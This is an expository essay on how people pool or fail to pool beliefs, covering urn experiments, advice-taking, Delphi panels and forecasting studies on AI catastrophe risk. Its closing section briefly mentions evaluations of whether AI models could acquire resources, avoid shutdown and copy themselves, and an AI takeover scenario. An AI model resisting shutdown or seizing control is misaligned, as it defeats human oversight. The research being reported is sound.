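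Working backwards from an average is hard, and one person's mistake can spoil the calculation for everybody. Suppose Ben is cautious and reports 80% instead of 92%. The average is then 53.6%, and Ann calculates that the other two reports add up to 130 points. No pair of results gives exactly that total. Four and ten successes come closest, at 129, and would put her probability at 92%. Four and nine, at 127, would put it at 84%, and five and seven, at about 134, would put it at 69%. Ann can still tell that the others had more successes than she did, but she can no longer work out their exact results. For perfect pooling, Ann and Ben must therefore each reason perfectly and know that the other does too.

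Subjects may also have had a reason not to report their real estimates. McKelvey and Page had argued that subjects could do no better than to be myopic, choosing whatever report pays best in the current round and ignoring its effect on later ones. Hanson (1996), in *Correction to McKelvey and Page, "Public and Private Information"*, found that their proof fails because they had miscalculated what myopic subjects would report under the experiment's payoffs. Hanson writes in *Robin Hanson's Social Science Publications with Short Abstracts* that this leaves no game-theoretical predictions to compare with the results.

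The correction leaves the data and the comparison with honest, perfect reasoners intact, but it means some of the shortfall could come from subjects who distorted their reports to influence the average. The final jump doesn't rule this out, because seeing the actual throws would correct subjects whether the average had misled them or they had misread it. McKelvey and Page's result therefore supports the last of the four explanations, bad reasoning or dishonest reports, but doesn't show which of the two was responsible.

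Convergence on an average can even reduce accuracy. Lorenz (2011) had 144 subjects answer factual questions over five rounds and showed some of them either the average of the others' answers or every answer. Even this mild influence could undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's combined estimate to be better than its members' own estimates. The subjects came to agree partly by copying one another, which adds no evidence.

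### Public draws that drive people apart

McKelvey and Page's subjects had the kind of evidence that is easiest to pool, because every throw favored one source over the other. Andreoni and Mylovanov chose a kind that is harder to pool, in which private evidence is uninformative until public evidence arrives. They used four urns, each with two compartments.

| Urn | First compartment | Second compartment | Group |
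|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 green, 1 red | 3 white, 1 black | 1 |
| B | 1 green, 3 red | 1 white, 3 black | 1 |
| C | 3 green, 1 red | 1 white, 3 black | 2 |
| D | 1 green, 3 red | 3 white, 1 black | 2 |

The experimenters picked an urn at random, and subjects bet on whether it came from Group 1 or Group 2. Each subject first saw one private draw from the first compartment, then 14 public draws. In half of the 24 runs, all the public draws came from the second compartment.

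Suppose Ann privately sees a green ball and Ben a red one. Ann now thinks there is a 75% chance that the first compartment is mostly green, and Ben thinks there is a 25% chance. Each group has one mostly green urn and one mostly red urn, so Ann and Ben have learned nothing about the group and both remain at 50% on it.

Then the public draws start coming up white. Ann expects mostly green, so she takes a mostly white second compartment as evidence for urn A and therefore Group 1, while Ben, who expects mostly red, takes it as evidence for urn D and therefore Group 2.

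| White draws minus black draws | Chance that the second compartment is mostly white | Ann's estimate for Group 1 | Ben's estimate for Group 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 75% | 63% | 38% | 25 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 4 | 99% | 74% | 26% | 49 |

Ann and Ben agree completely about the second compartment, but each white ball makes them both surer of it, and this moves their opinions about the bet apart. The same happened in principle with the subsidy studies, but that disagreement came from a difference in priors, and no amount of talk could have removed it. Ann and Ben disagree because each has made a single private draw, and they would close the gap at once by telling each other what they drew. Andreoni and Mylovanov compare this to a public debate over whether to help rebels against a foreign dictator. If people have formed different private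 views of the dictator over the years, good information about the rebels can divide them further.

Andreoni and Mylovanov ran the experiment with 48 undergraduates in eight sessions of six. After each draw, subjects could place up to nine bets on each group. Every bet on the right group earned ten points, but the first bet on a group cost one point, the second cost two, and so on. Someone who is 75% sure of Group 1 does best with seven bets on it and two on Group 2, so the bets show how likely a subject thinks each group is.

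The bets moved apart over the rounds much as the theory predicts. In the other half of the runs, where the public draws came from both compartments, the subjects' private draws mattered less and less, and disagreement became less frequent.

### What happened after everyone's bets came out

After the last draw, the experimenters told the group how many bets its members had placed on each side in all previous rounds, and subjects bet once more. For perfect reasoners, these totals are enough to end the disagreement. Suppose four of the six saw green and two saw red, and the public draws have shown that the second compartment is mostly white. Each round, the four place seven bets on Group 1 and two on Group 2, and the other two do the reverse. Anyone can infer the four greens and two reds from the resulting split of 32 bets to 22. The pooled odds on a mostly green compartment are 9 to 1, so everyone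 should move to about 90% for Group 1, including the two who had been at 25%.

In the last round, the subjects still disagreed in 9 of the 24 runs. Of the 144 decisions in that round, 16 went against the side with the most bets, although that side was right in 21 of the 24 runs. Practice did not help, as two of those 16 decisions came in the sessions' first runs, five in the second and nine in the third. Subjects gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight of other people's (0.039 against 0.015 in Andreoni and Mylovanov's estimate), when the two should have been equal.

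Much of this comes from a minority of subjects who made a mistake in the first round. After one private draw, a correct reasoner has no reason to favor either group, but about 20% of subjects placed clearly unequal bets. Other mistakes, such as betting too much or too little on both groups, became rarer over the session, but unequal betting did not. In the last round, the subjects who made this mistake gave their own bets more than ten times the weight of everyone else's. The remaining subjects gave their own bets about 50% more weight than other people's, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size.

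In the Overcoming Bias post *Disagreement Experiment*, Hanson attributes these figures to the fifth of participants who reason badly. In his interpretation, most people discount the others about as much as they should, given that some reason badly, and the main problem is that the poor reasoners don't know they are. He suggests repeating the experiment after showing everyone that the poor reasoners have left.

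Some discount is sensible because a group of six contains one such person on average. If one of the four who saw green bets as if they had seen red, both totals come to 27 bets, and a correct reading of them gives 50% instead of 90%.

But subjects with no evidence that they reason better than the others should discount their own bets as much as they discount the others' bets. The first round did give them some evidence about their reasoning, since a subject who had bet heavily on one group after a single draw could have rechecked that reasoning and found the error. The subjects with the most reason to doubt themselves did so the least, which is what a self-favouring prior would produce.

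Andreoni and Mylovanov attribute the lasting disagreement to a lack of common knowledge of rationality, meaning that subjects did not take it for granted that the others reason well. They rejected different priors about the urns as an explanation because the experiment made the prior probabilities so plain. Their results fit a mixture of the remaining explanations, in which a minority reasoned badly and the rest had some reasonable doubt about whether others reasoned well. However, subjects saw the totals once and bet once. In a longer exchange, the careful majority might have come closer together, though it is hard to see why the minority would have.

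### One's own draws and other people's

Economists have much more evidence on this kind of discount, from experiments in which subjects guess one after another which of two urns is in use. Each subject sees one private draw and all the earlier guesses. Once several people in a row have guessed the same urn, the next subject is usually more likely to be right by following them, even if the subject's own draw points to the other urn. If everyone does this, the later guesses reveal nothing new, which economists call an information cascade.

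In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Georg Weizsäcker (2010) combined the data from 13 such experiments to estimate how likely a subject's own draw had to be misleading before the subject would go against it. A subject who wants to earn as much as possible should go against the draw whenever the odds that it is misleading are better than 1 to 1. The average subject did so only when the odds were better than 2 to 1. Andreoni and Mylovanov note that this is close to their own result.

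Other people's mistakes don't justify the discount either. Weizsäcker calculated the odds from what happened in the experiments, so they already allow for earlier subjects' bad guesses, and following paid on average whenever the odds were better than 1 to 1. Subjects who still required 2 to 1 either overestimated how often others go wrong or gave their own draw too much credit, and they lost money as a result.

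People might discount others' guesses and bets because they are indirect evidence, and the discount might disappear if people saw the draws themselves. The final jump in McKelvey and Page's experiment suggests this, as does the half of Andreoni and Mylovanov's runs in which the missing information came from public draws.

The economist John Conlon and colleagues tested this more directly in *Not Learning from Others* (2022). Subjects guessed the mix of colors in an urn after some draws of their own and some by a teammate. Their guesses responded substantially less to the teammate's draws than to their own. This was true when the two had to talk to learn each other's draws, when the experimenter reported the teammate's draws exactly, and even when subjects watched the teammate draw the balls. In an earlier experiment with married couples in Chennai, India, the same group had found that husbands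 responded less than half as much to their wives' draws as to their own, whereas wives responded equally to their own draws and their husbands'.

Someone who has watched the draw has none of the usual reasons to discount others, because there is no private information left and no estimate that the other person could have got wrong or lied about. Conlon and colleagues also ruled out confusion and poor memory. The weight subjects gave the information depended on whether they had done something themselves to get it. This also explains why direct evidence worked in the other two experiments. The public draws in Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment belonged to no one, so no subject could treat them as someone else's. Of the four explanations, only bad reasoning fits Conlon and colleagues' result.

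Hanson and William Nelson ran an experiment aimed specifically at the agreement theorems but did not publish it. Cowen and Hanson cite it as evidence that people in the laboratory continue to disagree, and that they can publicly predict whether another person's opinion will be above or below their own. They give neither the design nor any figures, so the experiment adds little to the published ones. Its conclusion is plausible, though, because people who give their own draws twice the weight of other people's would be as predictable as the witnesses John and Mary.

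### Disagreement without private information

All these subjects began with different evidence. In an experiment with no private information, perfect reasoners with a common prior would agree throughout, even without exchanging estimates. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2023) set up such an experiment in *Cognitive Ability and Perceived Disagreement in Learning*.

Pairs of subjects learned about two urns, one with two orange balls and one purple, and the other with one orange and two purple. Both members of a pair then saw the same thirty draws from one of the urns. After each draw, they reported how likely each urn was and what they thought their partner believed. An orange ball doubles the odds on the mostly orange urn and a purple ball halves them, so drawing five more orange balls than purple makes that urn 97% likely. Thirty draws from the mostly orange urn produce an expected surplus of ten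 orange balls, which would make it 99.9% likely.

The partners disagreed anyway, and their disagreement could persist or even grow as more balls were drawn. Evdokimov and Garfagnini had first given everyone a short test of questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Subjects who did well on it reported more accurate probabilities, and partners' reports differed more when their test scores were further apart.

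They cite an earlier experiment by Jörg Oechssler and colleagues (2009) that shows how large such mistakes can be. One urn has seven red balls and three blue, the other has three red and seven blue, and twelve draws from one of them come up eight red and four blue. The correct probability that the draws came from the mostly red urn is 97%. People with high scores on a similar test said 69% on average, and people with low scores said 59%. The two averages were ten points apart on the same evidence, and both were at least 28 points too low.

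These mistakes also spoil the exchange of estimates. If Ann hears 69% from someone who has seen her own evidence plus eight reds and four blues of his own, and she assumes he reasons perfectly, she will conclude that he saw much weaker evidence, because a net surplus of one red ball justifies 70% in this example. Her estimate would leave out three quarters of the surplus he saw, even though her own arithmetic was correct.

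On average, Evdokimov and Garfagnini's subjects underestimated how far their partner's view was from their own. The most able subjects expected the least disagreement, even though they reasoned better than most of the people they were paired with. Subjects expected more disagreement when they were told that their partner had scored in the bottom half, but hearing that the partner had scored in the top half did not change their expectations.

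This fits the idea that people assume their partner reasons roughly as they do, unless they hear otherwise. That is a milder attitude than the contempt for opponents that Cowen and Hanson describe. But the partners never saw each other's estimates. Someone who expects to agree and then hears a very different number has to explain the difference, and may then decide that the other person reasons badly.

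People seem to understand how evidence should affect a person who thinks as they do. Agranov and Detkova asked subjects to predict how someone else would revise a belief after new evidence. When the two had the same prior, subjects expected no change on average, which is correct, since a person who could foresee the direction of the change should have made it already. When the priors differed, subjects expected the evidence to bring the other person closer to their own view, which is also correct for someone who believes their own prior is right. In the theory of disagreement, people must apply the same reasoning to a conversation, where their own opinion is the other person's new evidence.

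### Estimates that flatter

People have little reason to hope that an urn is one color rather than another, but many lasting disagreements concern things that people want to believe. Cowen and Hanson's charge of self-deception is mainly about those disagreements. Oprea and Yuksel (2021), in *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, therefore studied subjects' beliefs about their own intelligence instead of about an urn.

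In the experiment, 220 students, in sessions of 20, attempted ten puzzles from a standard IQ test. In the main version, with 100 of the students, the ten best scorers in each session formed a high group and the other ten a low group. Nobody learned which group they were in. For three minutes, each student used a slider to show how likely they thought they were to be in the high group. After 45 seconds, each student also saw the slider of a partner, and both knew they belonged to the same group, so the partner's belief was evidence about the student's own group. Both could keep adjusting their sliders and watching each other's until the three minutes ended.

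Before the partners saw each other's sliders, students in the high group put their chances of being in that group at 74% on average, and students in the low group put theirs at 59%. Exactly half the students were in each group, so the overall average should have been 50%, but it was about 67%.

Seeing the partner's slider halved the gap between partners, from about 28 points to 14, where it remained until the next stage of the experiment. Each partner could see where the other had stopped, so they knew they still disagreed. Nearly all the movement was upward. The partner with the lower estimate raised it by 17 points in the low group and by 9 in the high group, while the partner with the higher estimate did not lower it significantly. As a result, exchanging estimates, the only communication the experiment allowed, made students in the low group less accurate.

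Upward movement can occur without bias. Suppose Ann is at 60% and Ben at 80%, both started from 50%, and their evidence is independent. The pooled odds are 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1, so both should rise to 86%, even though Ben has heard from someone less optimistic than he is. But across both groups, perfect reasoners' average belief would start at 50% and stay there, because the low group would fall as much as the high group rose. Oprea and Yuksel found that correct updating could not easily explain the pattern, even if students failed to notice that their partners were overconfident.

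They ran two other versions, each with 60 students, to find the cause. In one, students estimated their position on the IQ test but never saw a partner's slider. In the other, students saw a partner's slider, but a random process had assigned the groups, so there was nothing to be proud of and nothing to learn from the partner. Beliefs did not drift in either version, so the rise required both a flattering belief and someone else who held it.

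Oprea and Yuksel conclude that students judged their partner's accuracy by whether they liked the answer, treating optimistic partners as well informed and pessimistic ones as poorly informed. The pessimists in this experiment were very willing to listen, whereas people with a self-favouring prior would discount everyone who disagreed with them. Tversky's suggestion to Aumann, that people disregard unpleasant information, describes the optimists better.

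Unlike subjects in an urn experiment, the students did not share a known prior, because they differed in their experience of taking tests and their opinions of their own ability. They were also paid through a lottery whose odds depended on how accurate their reported beliefs were. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people report less truthfully under this method when they receive more information about how it works. That could distort the level of the beliefs that Oprea and Yuksel measured, but it can't easily explain why beliefs rose in one version and not in the others, since all three used the same method.

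After 90 seconds, both partners saw the result of a test that was right 75% of the time about which group they were in. The students responded almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, giving bad news as much weight as good. For the students as a whole, the test results undid much of the effect of the exchange. Students who had ignored a pessimistic partner seconds earlier accepted bad news from the test, whose accuracy they knew. They didn't know how accurate a partner's slider was, so each student could decide how much weight to give it.

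## Expert panels and advice on real questions

In an urn experiment, the experimenter knows what every subject has seen, but on most real questions nobody knows what evidence each person has or where their priors came from. Researchers can still measure how much people revise their estimates after hearing each other's, and sometimes whether the revised estimates are closer to the truth. The evidence comes mainly from panels that revise their estimates over several rounds and from experiments in which one person receives another's advice.

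### The Delphi method

Aumann mentioned the Delphi technique as a practical way of reconciling experts' probabilities. It was developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute founded to advise the Air Force. One of RAND's first panels estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their anonymous first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to 167 to 360.

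Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, describes how a typical panel works:

1. Each member privately answers a questionnaire, for example about the year in which some technology will become available.
2. The organizers send everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and members revise their estimates if they wish.
3. Members whose answers are still far from the median give their reasons, which the organizers summarize for the others.
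4. The others reply with counterarguments, and everyone revises again.

Because the members are anonymous, nobody can dominate the panel by talking the most. The panel's answer is the median of the final estimates, and the organizers don't press for unanimity.

Even perfect reasoners might not pool their evidence in the first two steps, because a median can hide what one well-informed person knows, as it did when only Carl had seen the coin land. In a panel of twenty, the range of the middle half of the answers can hide it too. The requests for reasons give such a person a chance to share that knowledge.

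### Whether panels get closer to the truth

Because nobody could check the bomb panel's answer, *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported experiments with students on questions that an almanac could answer, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. After they saw the median and the middle range of their group's first answers, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80. When the median changed, it improved 64% of the time.

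The estimates converged much more than they improved, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. A narrow range at the end of a Delphi exercise therefore makes the panel look better informed than it is.

Members might converge because they learn from the others' answers, because they feel pressure to conform, or because they think about the question again. Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an experiment in which 23 people saw feedback before answering a second time and 11 did not. On most questions the two groups converged by similar amounts, and their second answers were equally accurate. Rethinking looked less helpful in later tests, in which two groups of students each answered 20 questions and then reconsidered them without feedback. Their medians improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16. The samples are small, but the results show that people's estimates can converge even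 if they learn nothing from each other.

Pressure to conform probably doesn't fully explain the convergence either. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little after feedback when the questions are about their personal values. This fits Aumann's view that reconciling probabilities makes sense only if people are implicitly exchanging information, although people may also just hold their values more firmly than their guesses about facts.

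In Dalkey's test of whether explanations help panels, a group that exchanged reasons improved no more than a group that saw only the numbers. But the students had few facts to offer each other, and Dalkey warns that exchanging solid information might work better than exchanging opinions. The result is therefore weak evidence about panels whose members know different facts, as when one has heard an alibi and another knows that the train was cancelled.

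Delphi did well against the alternatives that RAND considered. In a study by Robert Campbell, graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups free to use any other method were more accurate on 2. When the Delphi groups then discussed some of the indices face to face, their forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases. Still, in *Delphi Assessment*, a critical review published by RAND, Sackman (1974) advised against using Delphi until experiments had scientifically established its principles and methods.

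### Converging without learning

A group's members can become more accurate on average even if the group as a whole learns nothing. Suppose a quantity's true value is 100, and Ann, Ben and Carl estimate it at 90, 120 and 180. They hear that their average is 130. The table shows what happens if everyone moves their estimate halfway to the average, and what happens if one of them refuses to change theirs.

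| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Group average | Error of the group average | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 90 | 120 | 180 | 130 | 30 | 37 |
| All three move halfway | 110 | 125 | 155 | 130 | 30 | 30 |
| Ann doesn't move | 90 | 125 | 155 | 123 | 23 | 30 |
| Carl doesn't move | 110 | 125 | 180 | 138 | 38 | 38 |

If all three move halfway, the spread halves and the average individual error falls, but the group average is no better than before. It improves only if those who were closer to the truth move less than the others.

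Dalkey found that the students who kept their first answer to a question tended to have been more accurate than those who changed it, so the changes pulled the group toward the better answers. He also found that people moved further if their first answer was further from the truth, even among those equally far from the median. Hearing the median seems to have led some of them to use knowledge they had left out of their first estimate.

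Two later experiments appear to conflict on whether such influence helps. Lorenz's subjects saw each other's answers to factual questions and converged, but the group's collective error did not fall. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that group estimates reliably improved when everyone in the network had about equal influence. When one person was at the center of the network, the others moved toward that person's estimate, and the group's error was more likely to grow. Like Dalkey, Becker and colleagues attributed the improvement to more accurate people revising less.

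Lorenz's subjects also had roughly equal influence on each other, so equal influence does not guarantee an improvement. A group's better-informed members must also know that they are better informed, or at least act as if they do, and whether they do may vary from question to question.

### How far people move toward an adviser

In a panel, it is hard to tell how much weight each member gives to the others. Psychologists measure this more directly by asking someone for an estimate, showing them another person's estimate and then asking for a final answer. The weight of advice is how far the person moves toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two original estimates. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 1 for someone who adopts it and 1/2 for someone who takes the average.

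Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and then showed them other students' answers. In a sample question, the student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser thinks it was 1830. The canal opened in 1869, and the average of the two guesses is less than two years off. But the students gave advice a weight of only 0.27 on average, which here would mean a final answer of 1885.

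The students had no good reason to rank themselves above their advisers. Both groups came from the same student population, and the advisers' answers were off by an average of 50 years, compared with 56 for the students' own first answers. The students also earned a bonus for accuracy. Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

This mistake had little effect on the students' accuracy, because most of the benefit of a single adviser comes from giving the advice at least some weight. Even a small move toward the advice reduced their average error from 56 to 45 years, and giving it the extra weight would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%.

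Keeping one's own estimate reduces accuracy much more when several people give advice. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods, then showed them five other people's estimates before they gave a final answer. The students left their first answer unchanged in 52.5% of cases. Another group saw only a letter in place of each food's name, along with six estimates from people who knew what the food was.

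| Estimate | Average error in calories |
|---|---|
| Students' own first answer | 91 |
| Their final answer after seeing five others | 76 |
| Final answer of students who didn't know the food | 66 |
| Simple average of a student's own answer and the five others | 55 |

The students who knew the food did worse than those who didn't, although they had more information. Averaging two randomly chosen estimates would have been almost as accurate, so they wasted most of the information from the five advisers. They were still more confident than the students who had to rely on others.

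Ignoring other people completely makes sense only for someone who is much better than they are. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on Overcoming Bias, reports that of 2,231 players whose assessments could be scored, only 16% did better than the average group of five and only 5% did better than the average group of ten. Many of the students who didn't move must therefore have been wrong to think they could ignore the others.

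*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering more than 17,000 people. On average, people moved 37% of the way toward the advice when they had no particular information about the adviser's quality, 32% when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. People therefore give more weight to advisers who seem better, but on average they move less than halfway even toward those advisers' views.

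### Seeing one's own reasons

Yaniv attributes the discount to the fact that people can see the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. If this is correct, private information would sustain disagreement in a way that the agreement theorems leave out, because each person would give too little weight to evidence they cannot see.

Some of the results fit this explanation. Students whose first answers were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the others, presumably because they could think of more reasons for their own answers. The calorie experiment fits too, since students who didn't know the food had no such reasons. These students still did better than those who knew the food when Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel repeated the experiment without asking anyone for a first answer, so the students who knew the food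 resisted the others' estimates even without first committing to a number.

Even if people do think this way, it doesn't justify the average discount, because people who can see their own reasons may find them weak as well as strong. In the earlier example where people had tossed a coin either once or four times, someone with four tosses moved about a third of the way toward the other's estimate, while someone with one toss would have moved more than halfway. The average of the two is about 45%, close to the weight that Yaniv calculated as best. If private information were the only reason the students discounted advice, those who knew they were guessing should have relied heavily on their advisers and brought the average close to one half.

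People may also misjudge their own reasons. Dalkey asked students to rate their confidence or competence on each question, and found that those who rated themselves highly were no more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. Groups did tend to be more accurate on questions where their average rating was higher, so confidence seems to have been a better guide to how easy a question was than to whose answer to believe.

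Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested whether people discount advice because they can't see the adviser's reasons or because they believe they are better judges. People combining two other people's estimates usually averaged them, but people revising their own estimate often ignored the advice, even though both groups had received identical feedback about how accurate the earlier judgments had been. Neither explanation adequately accounted for the discount.

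Hidden reasons may add to the discount, but as Conlon's urn experiment showed, people also discount evidence that is in plain view.

### When all one can report is a number

The advisers in these experiments gave a number without reasons, which is all that someone with unshareable evidence can do. If two people start 60 points apart and each moves 37% of the way toward the other's first estimate, they end up about 16 points apart.

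A gap of that size after one exchange doesn't show that either of them reasoned badly. The two people who each had four coin tosses closed about the same share of their gap in their first exchange and agreed after the second. Private information can therefore explain a partial move at first. But if two people have a common prior, it explains their disagreement less well the longer they exchange exact estimates without getting closer.

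Delphi panels continue for several rounds, but most of the change comes early. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that the spread narrowed mainly between the first round and the second. In one of the RAND experiments, the answers were more accurate on the second round than on the fourth. The later rounds thus don't seem to inform people as they do in the theory, where people learn even from a repeated estimate. Because panel members see only a summary, even perfect reasoners could stop revising before they had used all the group's information. But the students in the calorie experiment saw every estimate and still left much of the information unused, so the summary is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

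None of these studies can show how much of the remaining gap comes from different priors. Two people who disagree about how to estimate calories might move partway toward each other and then stop, and so might two people who undervalue each other's evidence. The comparison with a simple average shows only that the others' estimates contained useful information, not why people ignored it.

Someone with strong private evidence may also struggle to persuade others because that evidence often leads to an estimate far from everyone else's. In Yaniv's second experiment, the better-informed students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer, but only 0.17 to advice far from it. This is partly reasonable, since a surprising number is more likely to be a mistake, just as a surprising report lowered Ann's trust in Ben. But a listener who has only the number can't tell whether the adviser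 has made a mistake or knows something important.

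## Twenty-two forecasters on AI catastrophe

Unlike most of the questions used in the panels and advice experiments, the question of whether AI will destroy humanity has no answer that anyone can look up. Well-informed people's estimates of the probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has twice brought together people from both sides of this disagreement to exchange estimates and arguments.

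### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 169 forecasters. Of these, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on near-term questions.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had materially changed the other's view, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Their forecasts for the near future were often closer. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2030, and the superforecasters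 by 2035.

Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Others complained that few participants knew much about machine learning and that discussion had dwindled. The institute designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

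### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The other 11 participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organizers expected this group to put the risk above 10%, and began recruiting it from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

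The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant either "a human population remaining below 1 million for at least a million years" or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, for the same length of time. It had to begin before 2100. A future in which AI took control but left many people alive would therefore not count.

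The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky. Both groups then argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarized each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers chose 33 for ten-minute forecasts and developed four questions for forecasts that took about an hour. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

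| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised theirs and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

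Even the concerned group's five-point drop overstates what the two sides learned from each other. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments were starting to respond to AI. Three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the government response as their reason. One of these three went from 25% to 20%, as the group's median did. A fourth had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, which is the kind of thing one might learn in a debate. Of the remaining two, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and the other gave no reason.

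In percentage points, the concerned group's median moved a fifth of the way toward the skeptics', and the skeptics' median moved less than a thousandth of the way toward the concerned group's. Odds are a fairer measure for such small probabilities. The concerned group's odds fell from about 333 times the skeptics' to about 208 times. If each doubling of the odds counts as one step, the gap shrank from 8.4 steps to 7.7. The concerned group moved about 5% of the original gap and the skeptics about 3%. In advice experiments, people moved 37% of the way on average after seeing a single number.

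Academic opponents who collaborate also tend to keep their theories. About 34% of the scholars in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of them had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. The forecasters could not compromise in this way because they had to give a probability for a single event.

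### Did they know different things?

Private information is a poor explanation for this gap. The participants read and wrote about the same arguments, most of which had been public for years. One concerned participant, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Ume, thought that a clever combination of existing methods could lead to superintelligence, but did not want to go into detail in "a relatively public setting". Ume could still report an estimate, and people with a common prior who trusted Ume would have taken it as evidence. The hidden evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move someone from the skeptics' final median to the concerned group's.

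The participants also seem to have understood each other. At the end of the project, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists largely matched. For example, both sides wrote that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and that the concerned group thought nobody knew how to make powerful AI pursue the right goals. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

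Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate is the better description, because people can repeat an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants thought the other side still misunderstood their arguments.

### Questions that could bring them together

Perhaps the two sides agreed about what would make AI dangerous but disagreed about whether it would happen soon. If so, their estimates should converge once they know how AI has developed by 2030. The most promising question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by then that leading models could acquire resources, avoid being shut down and plan how to copy themselves.

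Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a skeptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found a danger, Blake and Yael would end up further apart, because the finding would raise Yael's estimate of the risk and barely change Blake's. They would come closer only if testers found nothing. Blake put the chance of a finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combined these into 22% and calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. No other question would clearly have closed more.

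This figure is less informative than it looks because the expected convergence comes almost entirely from replacing Yael's 31.5% with the lower combined figure. Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, average 22.9%, so Yael expects no change on average. The skeptics' estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise their estimate to 1%.

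A question can therefore have a small expected effect on a forecast but still change it a lot if the unlikely answer comes up. The median skeptic would raise their probability of AI catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the three abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance.

The participants' predictions about their own reactions were also unreliable. In one question, they predicted what their estimates would be if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median prediction was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour's thought on nearly the same question. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the study because governments were paying attention to AI.

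### Disagreement about when and how bad

The gap between the groups shrinks when the question covers more kinds of harm or a longer period.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
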